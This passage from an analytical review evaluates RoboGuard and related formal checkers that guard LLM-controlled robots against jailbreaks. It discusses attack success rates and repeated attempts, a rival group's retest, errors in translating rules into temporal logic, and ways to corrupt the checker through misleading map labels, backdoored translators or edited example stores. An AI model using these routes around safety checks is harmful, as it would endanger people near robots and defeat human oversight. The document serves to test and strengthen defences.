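An attacker who fails can try again, which raises the overall chance of success. If each attempt has a 5.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.948^20, or about 66%. At 2.3% per attempt, it is about 37%.

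Repeated attempts may not be independent, though, because the translator writes its formulas from the map and the rules. Ravichandran and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0, which minimizes variation in a model's output. If a building's map stays the same, the translator will probably write much the same formulas each time. Suppose the 5.2% average arose because one building in ten had a gap in its formulas that let half of all attempts there succeed, while none could succeed in the other nine. Twenty attempts in a randomly chosen building would then have about a 10% chance of at least one success, rather than the 66% expected if attempts were independent. Attempts in 20 different buildings would be closer to independent.

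Other factors raise the figure. An attacker who learns from each rejection should do better on later attempts. The translator's output may also vary more than one would expect from its temperature setting. *RIPA* (2026), a study of instructions injected into language-model-controlled robots, reports that models hosted by outside companies gave different results from run to run even at a temperature of 0. The same attack might therefore fail once and succeed when repeated.

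If the checker's gaps belong to particular buildings, an operator would find many of them by testing the checker on each building's map before using the robot there. If the gaps appear at random, such a test could miss them, and limiting the number of attempts would help more. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they don't break down successes by map or behaviour.

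### The physical robot

Ravichandran and colleagues also put the planner and the checker on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner. They wrote five phrasings of each of the seven behaviours, which made 35 harmful requests, and added ten safe tasks.

The planner refused all 35 direct requests. RoboPAIR's jailbreak versions of those requests succeeded in all 35 cases without RoboGuard and in none with it. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. The adaptive attacks were not run on the physical robot.

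Zero successes in 35 runs doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 35 independent runs is (1 − p)^35. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.082

A true rate of about 8% would still produce a perfect result one time in 20, so the trial can't rule out lower rates at the usual 95% level. *RIPA* shows the same problem in practice. With only five runs per attack, every model appeared to have a success rate of either 0% or 100%, so the study used 100 runs instead.

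Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that RoboGuard did better on the physical robot because they could create harder situations in simulation. This may be right, but chance alone could explain the difference. If the attack success rate on the physical robot were the same 2.3% as in simulation, all 35 attempts would fail about 44% of the time.

Unlike the simulation, the physical trial shows that the whole chain from mapping to plan rejection works on real hardware. However, it ran in an ordinary setting with sensors that had not been tampered with, and nobody tried to corrupt the map.

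### Safe tasks and other rules

The trials included safe tasks to test whether RoboGuard blocks ordinary work, since a checker that rejected every plan would also stop every attack. The planner completed 100% of these tasks both with and without RoboGuard. The indoor tasks included inspecting a plant, finding somewhere to sit, looking for a lost computer and counting chairs.

None of them requires the robot to approach a person or look closely at a tool, which are the actions RoboGuard's rules restrict. In one published example, the translator forbade the robot from entering any region where the map showed a person and from inspecting a knife, a hammer or a drill. These formulas stopped a bomb attack, but they would also stop a user from sending the robot to ask a colleague a question or to check whether the drill is still on the bench. A test that uses only plants and chairs can't show how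 often this would happen.

Ten tasks are also too few to rule out frequent errors. Even if they were a random sample of what users want, success on all ten would be consistent with the checker wrongly rejecting up to about 26% of safe tasks, by the same calculation as for the physical robot. Tasks chosen to be safe by a wide margin provide even less evidence about borderline cases.

In a supplementary experiment, Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard two other sets of rules and ran RoboPAIR against it again.

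| Setting | Rules | Harmful behaviours tested | Examples of safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster response, indoors | Do not obstruct first responders; avoid hazardous areas | Blocking an exit; entering a dangerous area | Triage people; check for a fire near a desk |
| Construction, outdoors | Respect privacy; do not harm others | Covert surveillance; driving into a person | Check for damage to a car; look for construction vehicles |

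RoboGuard let through one unsafe plan across both settings. In the disaster setting, RoboPAIR succeeded in 97.5% of runs without the checker and 2.5% with it. The planner completed all the safe tasks, including some in the disaster setting that involved people. Those tasks were possible because the designers had removed the privacy rule, since a rescue robot has to look at the people it finds.

This shows that a designer can change what the robot may do by editing a few sentences, without retraining a model or writing any logic. It doesn't show the effect of leaving a rule out, because the researchers tested each rule set only against behaviours it covers. They didn't report whether an attacker could make the disaster robot spy on someone or the construction robot enter a hazardous area. Those behaviours may be acceptable in their settings, but the disaster rules also don't mention driving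 into a person, which is not acceptable.

### Who decided which runs were harmful

An attack success rate is only as reliable as the judgements of whether each attack succeeded. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, two expert human annotators checked the jailbreaks. Ravichandran and colleagues don't say who labelled the RoboGuard runs, or whether the labellers knew which runs had used the checker.

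Wrong labels matter most when successes are rare. Without RoboGuard, a few wrong labels would change the success rate from 92% to 91% or 93%. With RoboGuard, the prepared RoboPAIR attack succeeded in about 5 of 210 runs, so five missed successes would double the rate.

The labels also require judgement, because a plan can look more or less harmful than it is. A robot that drives to an empty corner after a jailbreak hasn't hurt anyone, even if the planner's explanation describes an attack. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a 2024 study, POEF, in which many jailbreaks produced harmful-looking plans that the robot couldn't carry out. Counting such plans as successes would inflate the jailbreak success rate without the checker and exaggerate the improvement. Mistaking harmful plans for harmless ones would also make the checker look better than it is.

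### A retest by a rival group

The same five researchers wrote the RoboGuard paper and the RoboPAIR study, so they knew the attack well enough to run it properly. Their involvement in both isn't evidence of bias, but they also chose the harmful behaviours, the attack, the rules and the safe tasks, and could easily have overlooked the same problem in each. More generally, *When the World Is the Test Suite* observes that defences for robots tend to be specific to the attacks they were built for.

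An outside test appeared in October 2026. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, ran RoboGuard on its own 70 harmful requests, using RoboPAIR to turn them into jailbreaks. They compared it with three other defences:

- A language-model judge, which reviews one plan for the whole request and sends it back for revision.
- SafePlan, which screens the request, generates logical conditions for the task and checks the plan against them.
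- RuleGraph, their own method, in which language models write rules in plain language and check the plan against them at several stages.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker could see each defence's internal decisions. The prepared attack was also repeated with a 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in place of GPT-4o. The table gives successful attacks out of 70, converted from the reported percentages.

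| Defence | Prepared attack, GPT-4o | Adaptive attack, GPT-4o | Prepared attack, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 3 (4.3%) | 4 (5.7%) | 2 (2.9%) |
| RoboGuard | 4 (5.7%) | 7 (10.0%) | 7 (10.0%) |
| SafePlan | 2 (2.9%) | 6 (8.6%) | 5 (7.1%) |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no defence, the prepared attack succeeded 69 times out of 70. The retest therefore confirms the main result, that RoboGuard stops the great majority of these jailbreaks, including with a newer model. Attacks against RoboGuard succeeded about twice as often as Ravichandran and colleagues reported, but samples this small could differ that much by chance. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

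The language-model judge let through fewer attacks than RoboGuard in all three tests, though the difference was never more than five out of 70. The behaviours tested are openly harmful, and a language model can recognise a plan to run someone over without using formal logic. RoboGuard does have the practical advantage that an engineer can read the formula behind a failure. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to an error in the specification, which agrees with the original diagnosis.

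Taheri and colleagues had a reason to want RoboGuard to do badly, since they were promoting a competing method. RuleGraph's perfect score needs the same caution as RoboGuard's on the physical robot, because zero successful attacks in 70 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Taheri and colleagues don't claim that RuleGraph stops every possible attack.

Their labelling was better documented, with a language model labelling each plan and people verifying the labels. A third category covered cases in which the system neither carried out the harm nor fully refused the request. With RoboGuard, this happened in 8 of 70 cases with GPT-4o and 12 of 70 with Gemini. A stricter labeller might have called some of these plans harmful, and relabelling seven of the 12 Gemini cases would double RoboGuard's rate of harmful plans with that model.

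Neither group tested the most capable models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, as planner, translator or attacker. A better translator would probably write better formulas, but a better attacker would probably find more of the remaining gaps, so it isn't obvious whether the success rate would rise or fall. The test with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite doesn't answer this, because Taheri and colleagues replaced every model in the system at once and the result can't be traced to any one part.

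### A checker with hand-written rules under attack

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal checker, executable proof-constrained action (ePCA), that has a perfect record against several recent models. However, it protects payments and data, not robots. The "two-dimensional" adversarial systems mentioned in the abstract are two test scenarios, a payment system and a company network, rather than simulated robots moving on a plane.

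In ePCA, the language model may act only by filling in a fixed form, such as one for a transfer and its amount. Ordinary software turns the form into a logical formula without using a language model. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, then tests the proposed action against the system's current state and the rules. If they contradict each other, the action doesn't run.

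In the payment scenario, the agent starts at privilege level 1 with a daily limit of 500 and nothing sent. One rule requires the total sent to stay within the limit, and another allows a limit other than 500 only if the agent's privilege level is 10 or above. The language model's task is to pay out 600.

1. The agent sends 350. The total is 350, which is within the limit, so the payment goes through.
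2. The agent sends another 300. The total would be 650, which contradicts the first rule, so the solver blocks it.
3. The agent tries to raise the limit to 600. This contradicts the second rule because its privilege level is still 1, so the solver blocks it.
4. The agent tries to raise its own privilege level, which a further rule forbids.

Wu and colleagues tested 30 sequences that split a payment, 30 that tried to change the rules and 30 legitimate ones. They used six models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no valid runs, so the results cover the other five, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash. The framework blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate sequence.

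A conventional access-control system that examined each payment separately blocked only half of the attacks with four of the five models. A language-model judge blocked between 43% and 100%, depending on the model. The solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds per decision and the judge took about 15 seconds, but the first figure covers only the solver, while the second includes generating the judge's whole answer.

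In the network scenario, Kimi K2.5 played an agent trying to smuggle confidential data out of a company over 12 rounds. It could read the data only from the internal network, and reading it permanently marked the session. A rule barred marked sessions from connecting to the public internet. The agent read the data, failed to get it out and gave up. Wu and colleagues present this single run as a case study.

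Their proof that the system never enters a forbidden state depends on several assumptions:

- **Faithful actions:** The completed form captures everything that the action does, with no side effects missing from the model.
- **Fixed rules:** People write the rules, and the language model can't change them or the recorded state of the system.
- **No way round:** Every action goes through the checker, and nobody has tampered with the checker or the computer it runs on.
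- **A safe start:** The system satisfies the rules before the agent's first action.

The threat model is otherwise severe because it treats the language model itself as the attacker and assumes the attacker knows all the rules and how the checker works.

Given these assumptions, the zero success rate follows from the rules, and repeating the test would add almost no evidence. Every attack in the benchmark attempts something that a rule forbids, so none could succeed by finding a harm that the rules omit. Wu and colleagues say that the experiments illustrate how the mechanism works and aren't a statistical measure of security. They also acknowledge that an agent could exploit the gap left by any constraint the rule writers forgot.

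The RoboGuard trials are better evidence of real risk than the ePCA trials because they include the step most likely to go wrong, turning general rules into formulas for a particular place. Including that step is also why they, unlike the ePCA trials, show failures.

The assumption about faithful actions is the hardest to apply to robots. A designer can completely describe the effect of a transfer of 300, which changes a balance by 300. A form that records only a robot's destination omits the route, the people along it and whatever the robot is carrying, so the solver would miss the drive past the welder, just as RoboGuard's automaton could.

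## Measurements of the translation from rules into logic

Both groups that attacked RoboGuard traced the harmful plans it let through to its specification, so its protection depends on how well a translator turns rules into logic. Several teams have measured this kind of translation, but mostly on sentences unlike a robot's safety rules.

### Whose words become the specification

SELP, a robot planner from Purdue University, takes its specification from the user's command. A language model translates the command into LTL, and the software lets the planner write only steps that fit the formula. A mission checker from the University of California, Merced, also derives its formula from the user's request, then compares the robot's plan with that formula.

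These systems catch a planner that skips or misreads part of a command, but they don't protect against a hostile user, because the specification then expresses what that user wants. If someone orders the robot to drive into the welder in the workshop, a faithful translation contains F goto(workshop), and only plans that go there pass the check. Ravichandran and colleagues make this objection to LIMP, which also verifiably follows its user's instructions.

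Safety Chip and RoboGuard instead translate a designer's rules, so jailbreaking the planner doesn't by itself change the specification. In systems like Safety Chip, the translator only has to put a sentence such as "never enter the workshop" into logic. But somebody has to list the safety constraints by hand, which, as Ravichandran and colleagues point out, is impractical in places that nobody has described in advance. RoboGuard's translator must also decide which places and objects a general rule covers, which saves the designer a lot of work but leaves a safety judgement to a language model.

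### What a vote can correct

A language model may translate the same sentence differently each time. SELP therefore has the model translate the command several times, uses software to group the logically equivalent formulas, and takes the specification from the largest group.

Grouping by equivalence matters because formulas can look different and accept exactly the same plans, as these two do:

- G ¬goto(storeroom) ∧ G ¬goto(workshop)
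- G ¬(goto(storeroom) ∨ goto(workshop))

Software can compare two formulas φ₁ and φ₂ by testing whether any trace satisfies φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ or ¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂. If no trace satisfies either, the formulas are equivalent.

Voting works well against random errors. If each translation independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote of five is right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 about 95%. The real odds may be better, since wrong translations often differ and the correct translations can win with fewer than half the votes.

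Voting makes the result more consistent, but it makes accuracy worse when most translations share the same error. If a phrase leads the model to the same misreading nine times out of ten, a single translation is right 10% of the time, and a majority vote of five translations is right less than 1% of the time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, measured how common shared errors are. They had GPT-5.2 translate each instruction five times into signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL. The translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when they disagreed and 37.5% of the time when they agreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but a vote would not catch the errors that the translations share.

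A designer who is more worried about missed bans than unnecessary ones could skip the vote and join all the sampled formulas with "and", so that a ban applies if any sample contains it. The robot would lose some freedom of movement and would still be exposed to hazards that none of the samples cover.

### Accuracy on different tasks

The lowest well-known figures come from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies that calls specification the bottleneck for verifying language-model agents. It reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations are semantically correct, which means they express what was intended as well as having the right form. These figures come from one benchmark, Planetarium, and are not averages over the 38 studies. In Planetarium, models write planning problems in PDDL, a language that describes a task's objects, starting state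 and goal. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without examples, and the best model trained specially for the task scored 34.2%.

The figure doesn't transfer directly to RoboGuard, because a PDDL problem states what a robot should achieve, while a safety rule states what it must avoid. Dantas and colleagues also give the figure the lowest of their four certainty grades. For translation into temporal logic, they report well-formed output more than 90% of the time, but semantic error rates of at least 10% in open-ended settings.

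*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) studies translation into LTL itself, using a collection of 218,871 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, robotics and web services. Each requirement comes with definitions of its atomic propositions. A language model first writes the requirement in a restricted kind of English ("always, if p, then eventually q"), which ordinary software then converts into LTL without error. Only 27.8% of the resulting formulas were equivalent to the reference formula. General-purpose models did worse, often because they used propositions that the definitions didn't contain.

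The smallest test, in *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), has the best results. It used open models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, and most of its 70 requirements were bans or rules of the form "whenever a happens, b follows". The best system in the paper shows the model similar solved examples, forces its output to follow the grammar of LTL and returns error messages so that the model can correct its mistakes.

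| Source | Task | Translator | Well formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dantas and colleagues | Planning problems in PDDL | GPT-4o, no examples | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Technical requirements into LTL | NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | The same | GPT-4o, five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Benchmark instructions into LTL | GPT-5.2, twenty examples | not reported | 35% to 50%, by number of propositions |
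| Wang and colleagues | Benchmark instructions into STL | GPT-5.2, twenty examples | not reported | 52% |
| Andresel and colleagues | 70 common requirements into LTL | Qwen2.5-14B alone | 95.7% | 68.5% |
| Andresel and colleagues | The same | Qwen2.5-14B, best system | 97.1% | 78.6% |

The spread in scores probably reflects the tasks more than the models. Qwen2.5-14B is far smaller than GPT-5.2 but scores higher because the requirements it translated are simpler and resemble the solved examples. On 36 harder sentences from an earlier benchmark, Andresel and colleagues' best system got 75% right, which fell to 50% after they removed stored examples that closely matched the test sentences.

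Each score also depends on a reference formula that somebody wrote, and ordinary sentences often have more than one fair reading. "Every request is followed by a grant" could mean in the same step, in the next step or at some later time. When Andresel and colleagues accept other plausible readings, the 50% score rises to 63.9%. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could match every formula. A small model that the benchmark's makers trained on their own data errs only about 2% of the time, so some of GPT-5.2's errors may come from unfamiliarity with the benchmark's conventions.

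GPT-5.2, the newest translator in the table, dates from December 2025. Better models should make fewer errors in the logic, but they can't determine which meaning was intended when a rule is ambiguous.

### Well formed, satisfiable and wrong

Before NeuroNL2LTL outputs a formula, software runs three tests on it. The formula must parse, at least one trace must satisfy it, and at least one trace must violate it. The last two tests reject contradictions, which no plan could satisfy, and tautologies, which every plan satisfies.

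As many as 86.2% of outputs passed all three tests, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. Quansah and Bonnah's figures don't agree exactly on how many outputs passed with the wrong meaning, but they imply between 52% and 58% of the total. The tests examine only the formula, so a wrong translation can pass if it correctly expresses some other rule.

This happens easily in the three-room building. The rule is that the robot must never enter the workshop, and an attacker has produced a plan that sends the robot to the lobby and then the workshop.

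| Formula | Meaning | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬goto(workshop) | Never enter the workshop | Rejects |
| ¬goto(workshop) | Don't enter the workshop at the first step | Accepts |
| G ¬goto(storeroom) | Never enter the storeroom | Accepts |
| G ¬goto(workshop) ∨ G ¬goto(storeroom) | Stay out of at least one of the two rooms | Accepts |
| G ¬goto(workshop) ∧ G ¬goto(storeroom) | Stay out of both rooms | Rejects |

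Every formula here would pass the three tests. Errors like those in the middle rows also occur in practice. LTLGuard turned "p and q should not be both true" into ¬(p ∧ q), with no "always", so the formula constrains only the first step. Given "no request shall be granted", it wrote G ¬request, which forbids requests but does not restrict grants. In another run, it translated each of three requirements correctly but joined them with "or".

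Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed the tests. In 41, an operator covered the wrong part of the sentence. For example, (p U q) → r means something different from p U (q → r). In another 28, the translator had confused similar operators, such as "until" and the weaker form that doesn't require the awaited event to happen. Another 17 had wrong, missing or invented propositions.

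Andresel and colleagues argue that testing whether several rules can hold together also exposes translation errors. Their example has three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The faulty translation G ¬request, which means that no request is ever made, contradicts the third requirement, so the solver reports a conflict. The correct translation also produces a conflict, because the requirements themselves are inconsistent. Without the third requirement, both translations pass. In this example, therefore, the solver's result doesn't distinguish the correct translation from the faulty one.

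The consistency test doesn't help with a specification made only of bans. A robot that does nothing satisfies every ban, so the bans can't contradict each other, whichever rooms they name. RoboGuard's formulas are mostly bans.

### From general requirements to short bans

An equivalence score counts every mismatch as an error, but some mismatches are harmless in a safety checker. The last formula in the table also closes the storeroom, so it is not equivalent to the rule, but it still stops the attack. A translator that matches the reference 28% of the time could therefore block far more than 28% of attacks. The dangerous errors are those that let a harmful plan through, and no study in the table reports them separately.

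Quansah and Bonnah's reference formulas are also more complex than a ban on one room. They nest operators five levels deep on average, and the deepest has 22 levels, while the ban needs only an "always" and a "not". A formula that short leaves less room for the most common errors in Quansah and Bonnah's sample, misplaced scope and confused temporal operators.

Short instructions aren't always translated reliably, though. In the LTL tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 got 64.9% of the instructions with at most two propositions wrong, compared with 50.3% of the longer ones. Nearly all the errors in the short group were in the choice or arrangement of operators. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is where all the difficulty of a six-word instruction lies. Their sentences are odder than a typical safety rule ("if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)"), so this error rate doesn't carry over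 to RoboGuard either.

The largest difference is that RoboGuard's translator has to decide which objects a rule concerns, whereas the sentences in all these benchmarks already contain the whole rule and only need to be put into logic. Given the rule "don't harm anyone" and a map with a hundred objects, the translator could write flawless LTL that leaves out one relevant object. If a map contains ten hazards and the translator recognises each with a probability of 98%, independently, it catches all ten only about 82% of the time. None of the accuracy figures above measures this kind of omission.

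### RoboGuard's missing rules

Ravichandran and colleagues came closer to measuring the translation when they varied RoboGuard's translator and attacked each version. The normal translator reasons step by step, applying each rule to the map before it writes a formula. The researchers tested versions without this reasoning, with the temperature raised from 0 to 0.5, and with both changes. They ran RoboPAIR on maps of an office building and recorded the attack success rate.

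| Translator | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Without it | 12.8% | 25.7% |

The rates match 3, 9 and 18 successes in 70 runs, with one run for each harmful request. If those are the actual counts, chance could explain the difference between 3 and 9 but is very unlikely to explain the difference between 3 and 18. The checker's protection depends heavily on whether the translator is asked to reason, which is a small change to its instructions.

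Without reasoning, raising the temperature doubled the failures, which suggests unstable translations that voting can improve. With reasoning, it made no difference, so the remaining failures may be errors shared across samples, which SELP's voting would not correct. There were only three, too few to be sure.

These rates probably understate how often the formulas were flawed. Each run sought one particular harm, and an attack succeeds only if the planner happens to choose a plan that the formulas fail to forbid. If a specification banned the knife but omitted the drill, the omission would not show up when the planner chose the knife.

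Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the missed rules to two causes. Some rules were complex, for instance because they concerned the order of events. Others depended on what an object could be used for, and in some runs the translator had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. A better grasp of LTL would help with the first cause but not the second, which requires anticipating how objects could be misused.

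More capable models may well have more of that imagination, and Ravichandran and colleagues expect advances in reasoning to help. They also expect the translation to become harder, because robots in complicated places will need larger maps and longer lists of rules. With more objects on the map, a model has more chances to overlook one.

### Deliberate corruption

The errors described so far are accidental. An attacker would try to cause one deliberately, most obviously by telling the translator to drop a rule. RoboGuard prevents this by keeping the user's words out of the translator's input. If a user claims that the welder has gone home, the planner may plan as if it were true, but the ban on the workshop remains.

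The isolation covers only one channel, because the translator still reads the world model. The world model arrives as text in the same prompt as the rules and includes the names of places and objects. What an attacker can do with those names depends on their source. If an object detector picks each label from a fixed list, an attacker can at most cause a wrong label. If the mapping software writes free descriptions of what the camera sees, or copies text from signs, words from the surroundings can enter the prompt. Users' words can also enter it if they are allowed to name rooms. A misleading name could lead the translator to treat a hazard as harmless, even if the rules are unchanged.

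A misleading name can lead the translator to the wrong conclusion even when the map is accurate about where everything is, which is a different problem from a map that shows the welder in the wrong room.

Removing descriptions from the map is the obvious precaution, but it makes translation less accurate. Quansah and Bonnah found that their translator's accuracy fell from 27.8% to 19.3% without the definitions of its propositions. A translator given only the label "region_7" has no information that region 7 is a workshop.

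An attacker may also tamper with the translator, as the Binghamton team did with a planner, so that a hidden trigger makes it leave out a ban. If the same model plans and translates, as GPT-4o did in RoboGuard, tampering with it can affect both jobs. With models from separate suppliers, an attacker would have to corrupt both, although similar training could still give them similar weaknesses.

Published tests cover only parts of this problem. The strongest adaptive attackers in RoboGuard's tests could see the map and the formulas but couldn't change the map, so those tests measured only whether attackers could find existing gaps. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised world model would cause safety failures.

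LTLGuard's translator looks up solved examples in a stored collection. In a small demonstration, Andresel and colleagues changed the formula attached to one example, and the translator's output changed to match. They did this to show that an organisation can teach the system its preferred reading of an ambiguous phrase, but an attacker who can edit the collection can alter translations the same way.

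Dantas and colleagues describe adversarial evaluation of the whole chain, from rules to enforcement, as "systematically absent". They base that judgement on the studies they collected, and when they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed. Tests of translators under attack may therefore exist outside their collection. Their review is still enough to conclude that operators can't yet rely on an established body of such tests.

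### Relying less on the translator

A person who reads the formulas before the robot uses them can catch errors that automatic tests miss. An earlier system, nl2spec, splits each sentence into parts and lets the user correct the translation of each part. On the 36 hard sentences that Andresel and colleagues used, this raised accuracy from 58.3% to 86.1% with one model, but only from 47.2% to 58.3% with another.

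RoboGuard's formulas change as the robot explores, so nobody could approve each one in advance without slowing the robot down. An operator can check bans without reading logic, though. Software can list the forbidden places and objects, and the operator can review the list once per building and again when something new appears on the map. Because omissions are hard to spot in a list of forbidden things, it may work better to list what the robot is allowed to approach. A drill that someone forgot to ban would then appear on the list.

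NeuroNL2LTL can produce plain-English explanations for reviewers who can't read LTL. If a language model writes the explanation, that translation could also be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked formulas automatically by having one model turn each formula back into English and another compare the result with the original instruction. When one STL translation was right and another wrong, the wrong one got the more suspicious score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining this score with the five-sample agreement test raised the figure to about 71%.

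Another option is to restrict what the translator can write, but forcing its output to follow the full grammar of LTL is not enough. When Andresel and colleagues put the grammar in Qwen2.5-14B's prompt and enforced it, 97.1% of the formulas were valid, but the share that were correct fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. Their best system's gains came mainly from the solved examples.

A much narrower grammar would help more with safety rules. Ordinary software could write the "always", the "not" and the "and", and the language model would only choose propositions from the list that the map allows. This would stop the model from forgetting the "always", joining two bans with "or" or inventing a proposition, but the model could still ban the wrong room or leave one out. A designer would need more templates for rules about order, such as checking in at the lobby before entering the storeroom. Templates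 fail on rules they don't cover. NL2LTL, which fits sentences into fixed patterns, got 2.7% of the 36 hard sentences right.

Wang and colleagues let the translator abstain. Their system scores each translation for suspicion, using the two signals above, and accepts it only if the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold with several hundred examples whose correct formulas they already knew. The designer chooses a risk budget α, and the method guarantees that, on average,

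P(the system accepts the translation and it is wrong) ≤ α

With an error budget of 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. It accepted none of the LTL translations, because the known examples contained too many errors for any threshold to meet the budget. It accepted 88.9% of the translations into a third logic, which describes how objects are arranged in space, because the translator was trained for that task and had an error rate of about 15%.

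The 10% error budget applies to all instructions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system accepts 34.7% of translations and wrong accepted translations use up the full 10%, then about 29% of the accepted ones are wrong. That is better than the original 48%, but far above the 10% that a reader could mistake for the error rate of accepted formulas.

The guarantee also assumes that new instructions resemble the known examples, and an attacker has reason to choose ones that don't. Wang and colleagues tested a mild mismatch by setting the threshold on instructions of one difficulty and applying it to instructions of another. In four of six such tests, the risk exceeded the 10% budget, reaching 15.1% in the worst case. A filter that rejects unusual-looking instructions brought three of the four back under the budget, but it did not help in the worst case, where the new instructions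 looked ordinary.

Someone must also decide what the robot does when the translator abstains on a safety rule. If the robot carries on without the rule, an attacker benefits by making the translator uncertain. Stopping to ask a person is usually better, because the attacker can then only halt the robot.

Engineers can also write the formulas by hand, as SafeTap's did, which avoids the translator and the risks from misleading names and a tampered model. Where hazards change too much for fixed rules to suffice, hand-written formulas can still set minimum requirements alongside the generated ones. If software joins a hand-written formula φ_h to the translator's formula φ_t with "and", every plan that satisfies φ_h ∧ φ_t also satisfies φ_h, so translator errors or tampering can't remove a hand-written rule.

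A corrupted translator could still add harmful requirements. It might ban every room, which would immobilise the robot, or write F goto(workshop), which could send the robot to the workshop after RoboGuard rejects a plan. A hand-written ban on the workshop would make the combined formula impossible to satisfy, which software can detect before the robot moves. If the welder is somewhere that no hand-written rule covers, the narrow grammar protects better, because a translator that can only write bans can't require the robot to go anywhere.

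## What the checker's vocabulary can and cannot express

Even if a designer checks every formula or writes them all by hand, a formula can mention only what the atomic propositions record. That is why no formula could distinguish the trip with the lit blowtorch from the trip with the parcel. The proof of this limit is short, and applying it to RoboGuard's seven test behaviours separates the harm that the checker can recognise from the harm it can block only by banning harmless work too.

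### Executions that share a trace

If a harmful execution e₁ and a harmless execution e₂ both produce the trace w, then for every formula φ over the vocabulary, the checker either accepts both or rejects both.

The proof starts with the smallest parts of φ and works up to the whole formula, showing that at every step each part has the same truth value in both executions.

1. An atomic proposition is true at a step if it belongs to the set that the trace lists for that step. Both executions have the same sets.
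2. The truth of "not", "and" and "or" depends only on the formulas they join, whose values already agree.
3. The truth of "next" and "until" depends only on the values of their parts at that step and later steps of w, which also agree. "Always" and "eventually" are shorthand for formulas built from "until".

So φ has the same truth value at the first step of both executions, and that value is the verdict.

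The argument also applies beyond LTL, since any deterministic program that reads only the trace gives both executions the same verdict. Better translation can't help, because the translator only chooses φ and the proof covers every φ. When a translator bans the storeroom by mistake, a better translator might find the correct formula, but no correct formula exists for the blowtorch.

The same limit appears in work on software agents. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes two runs that look identical to a monitor, although one sends data containing secrets. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a gate that must decide before each irreversible action. The gate can stop every violation without blocking any compliant action if and only if the policy is a safety property and a machine using the available predicates (yes-or-no tests, like atomic propositions)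 can recognise the permitted histories. "Never bring anything burning into the lobby" meets the first requirement but not the second, because RoboGuard's predicates don't report burning.

The designer must then forbid both executions or allow both. Suppose users request 100 trips to the lobby and the robot has a lit blowtorch on one of them. Banning the trips prevents the harmful one but also blocks 99 useful ones, while allowing them lets all 100 through. A checker that rejects a random share r of trips falls between these results, because on average it blocks r of the harmless trips and misses 1 − r of the harmful ones. Ray proves more generally that, if blocking doesn't change what the planner proposes next, no rule or combination of rules can have fewer false blocks at a given miss rate than the best rule using the same information.

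In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a tool for checking rules written for autonomous systems, a rule set is overly restrictive if obeying it rules out a desirable behaviour, and insufficient if obeying it still allows an undesirable one. When a desirable and an undesirable execution have the same trace, every rule set is one or the other. Knowing how rarely the harmful execution occurs isn't enough to choose between these faults when there is an attacker, because the attacker decides how often it occurs.

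### RoboGuard's functions and the seven behaviours

The planner in RoboGuard's trials had six functions. The functions "goto" and "map_region" take a region, and "inspect" takes an object and a free-text question, which a vision-language model answers from the camera. Both "answer" and "clarify" take free text for the user, and "replan" takes no input. None takes speed, force, duration or the robot's load as an input.

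The propositions are less detailed than the functions. The formulas that Ravichandran and colleagues publish contain terms such as inspect(person_1), which leave out the question being asked. Asking whether a car is damaged and asking who is sitting in it would therefore give the same proposition.

The table sets out the seven harmful behaviours in these terms.

| Behaviour | What the trace can show | What makes it harmful | What a formula can ban or require |
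|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a restricted area | The region | The region | Ban that region |
| Carrying a bomb to people | The region | The load | Ban every region with a person in it |
| Driving into someone | The region | Speed and contact | The same |
| Knocking a shelf onto someone | The region and the inspected object | Force and contact | The same |
| Blocking an exit | The doorway | How long the robot stays | Require the robot to leave, or ban the doorway |
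| Finding a weapon | The inspected object | The user's purpose | Ban inspecting knives and tools |
| Secretly watching someone | The inspected person | Purpose, and the text of questions and answers | Ban inspecting people |

The propositions can directly express only the restricted area, and only if the map marks it as hazardous. The other six behaviours are expressed by proxy, with a formula that bans something that usually accompanies the harm. A ban on every region with a person in it covers three behaviours, although their causes have little in common.

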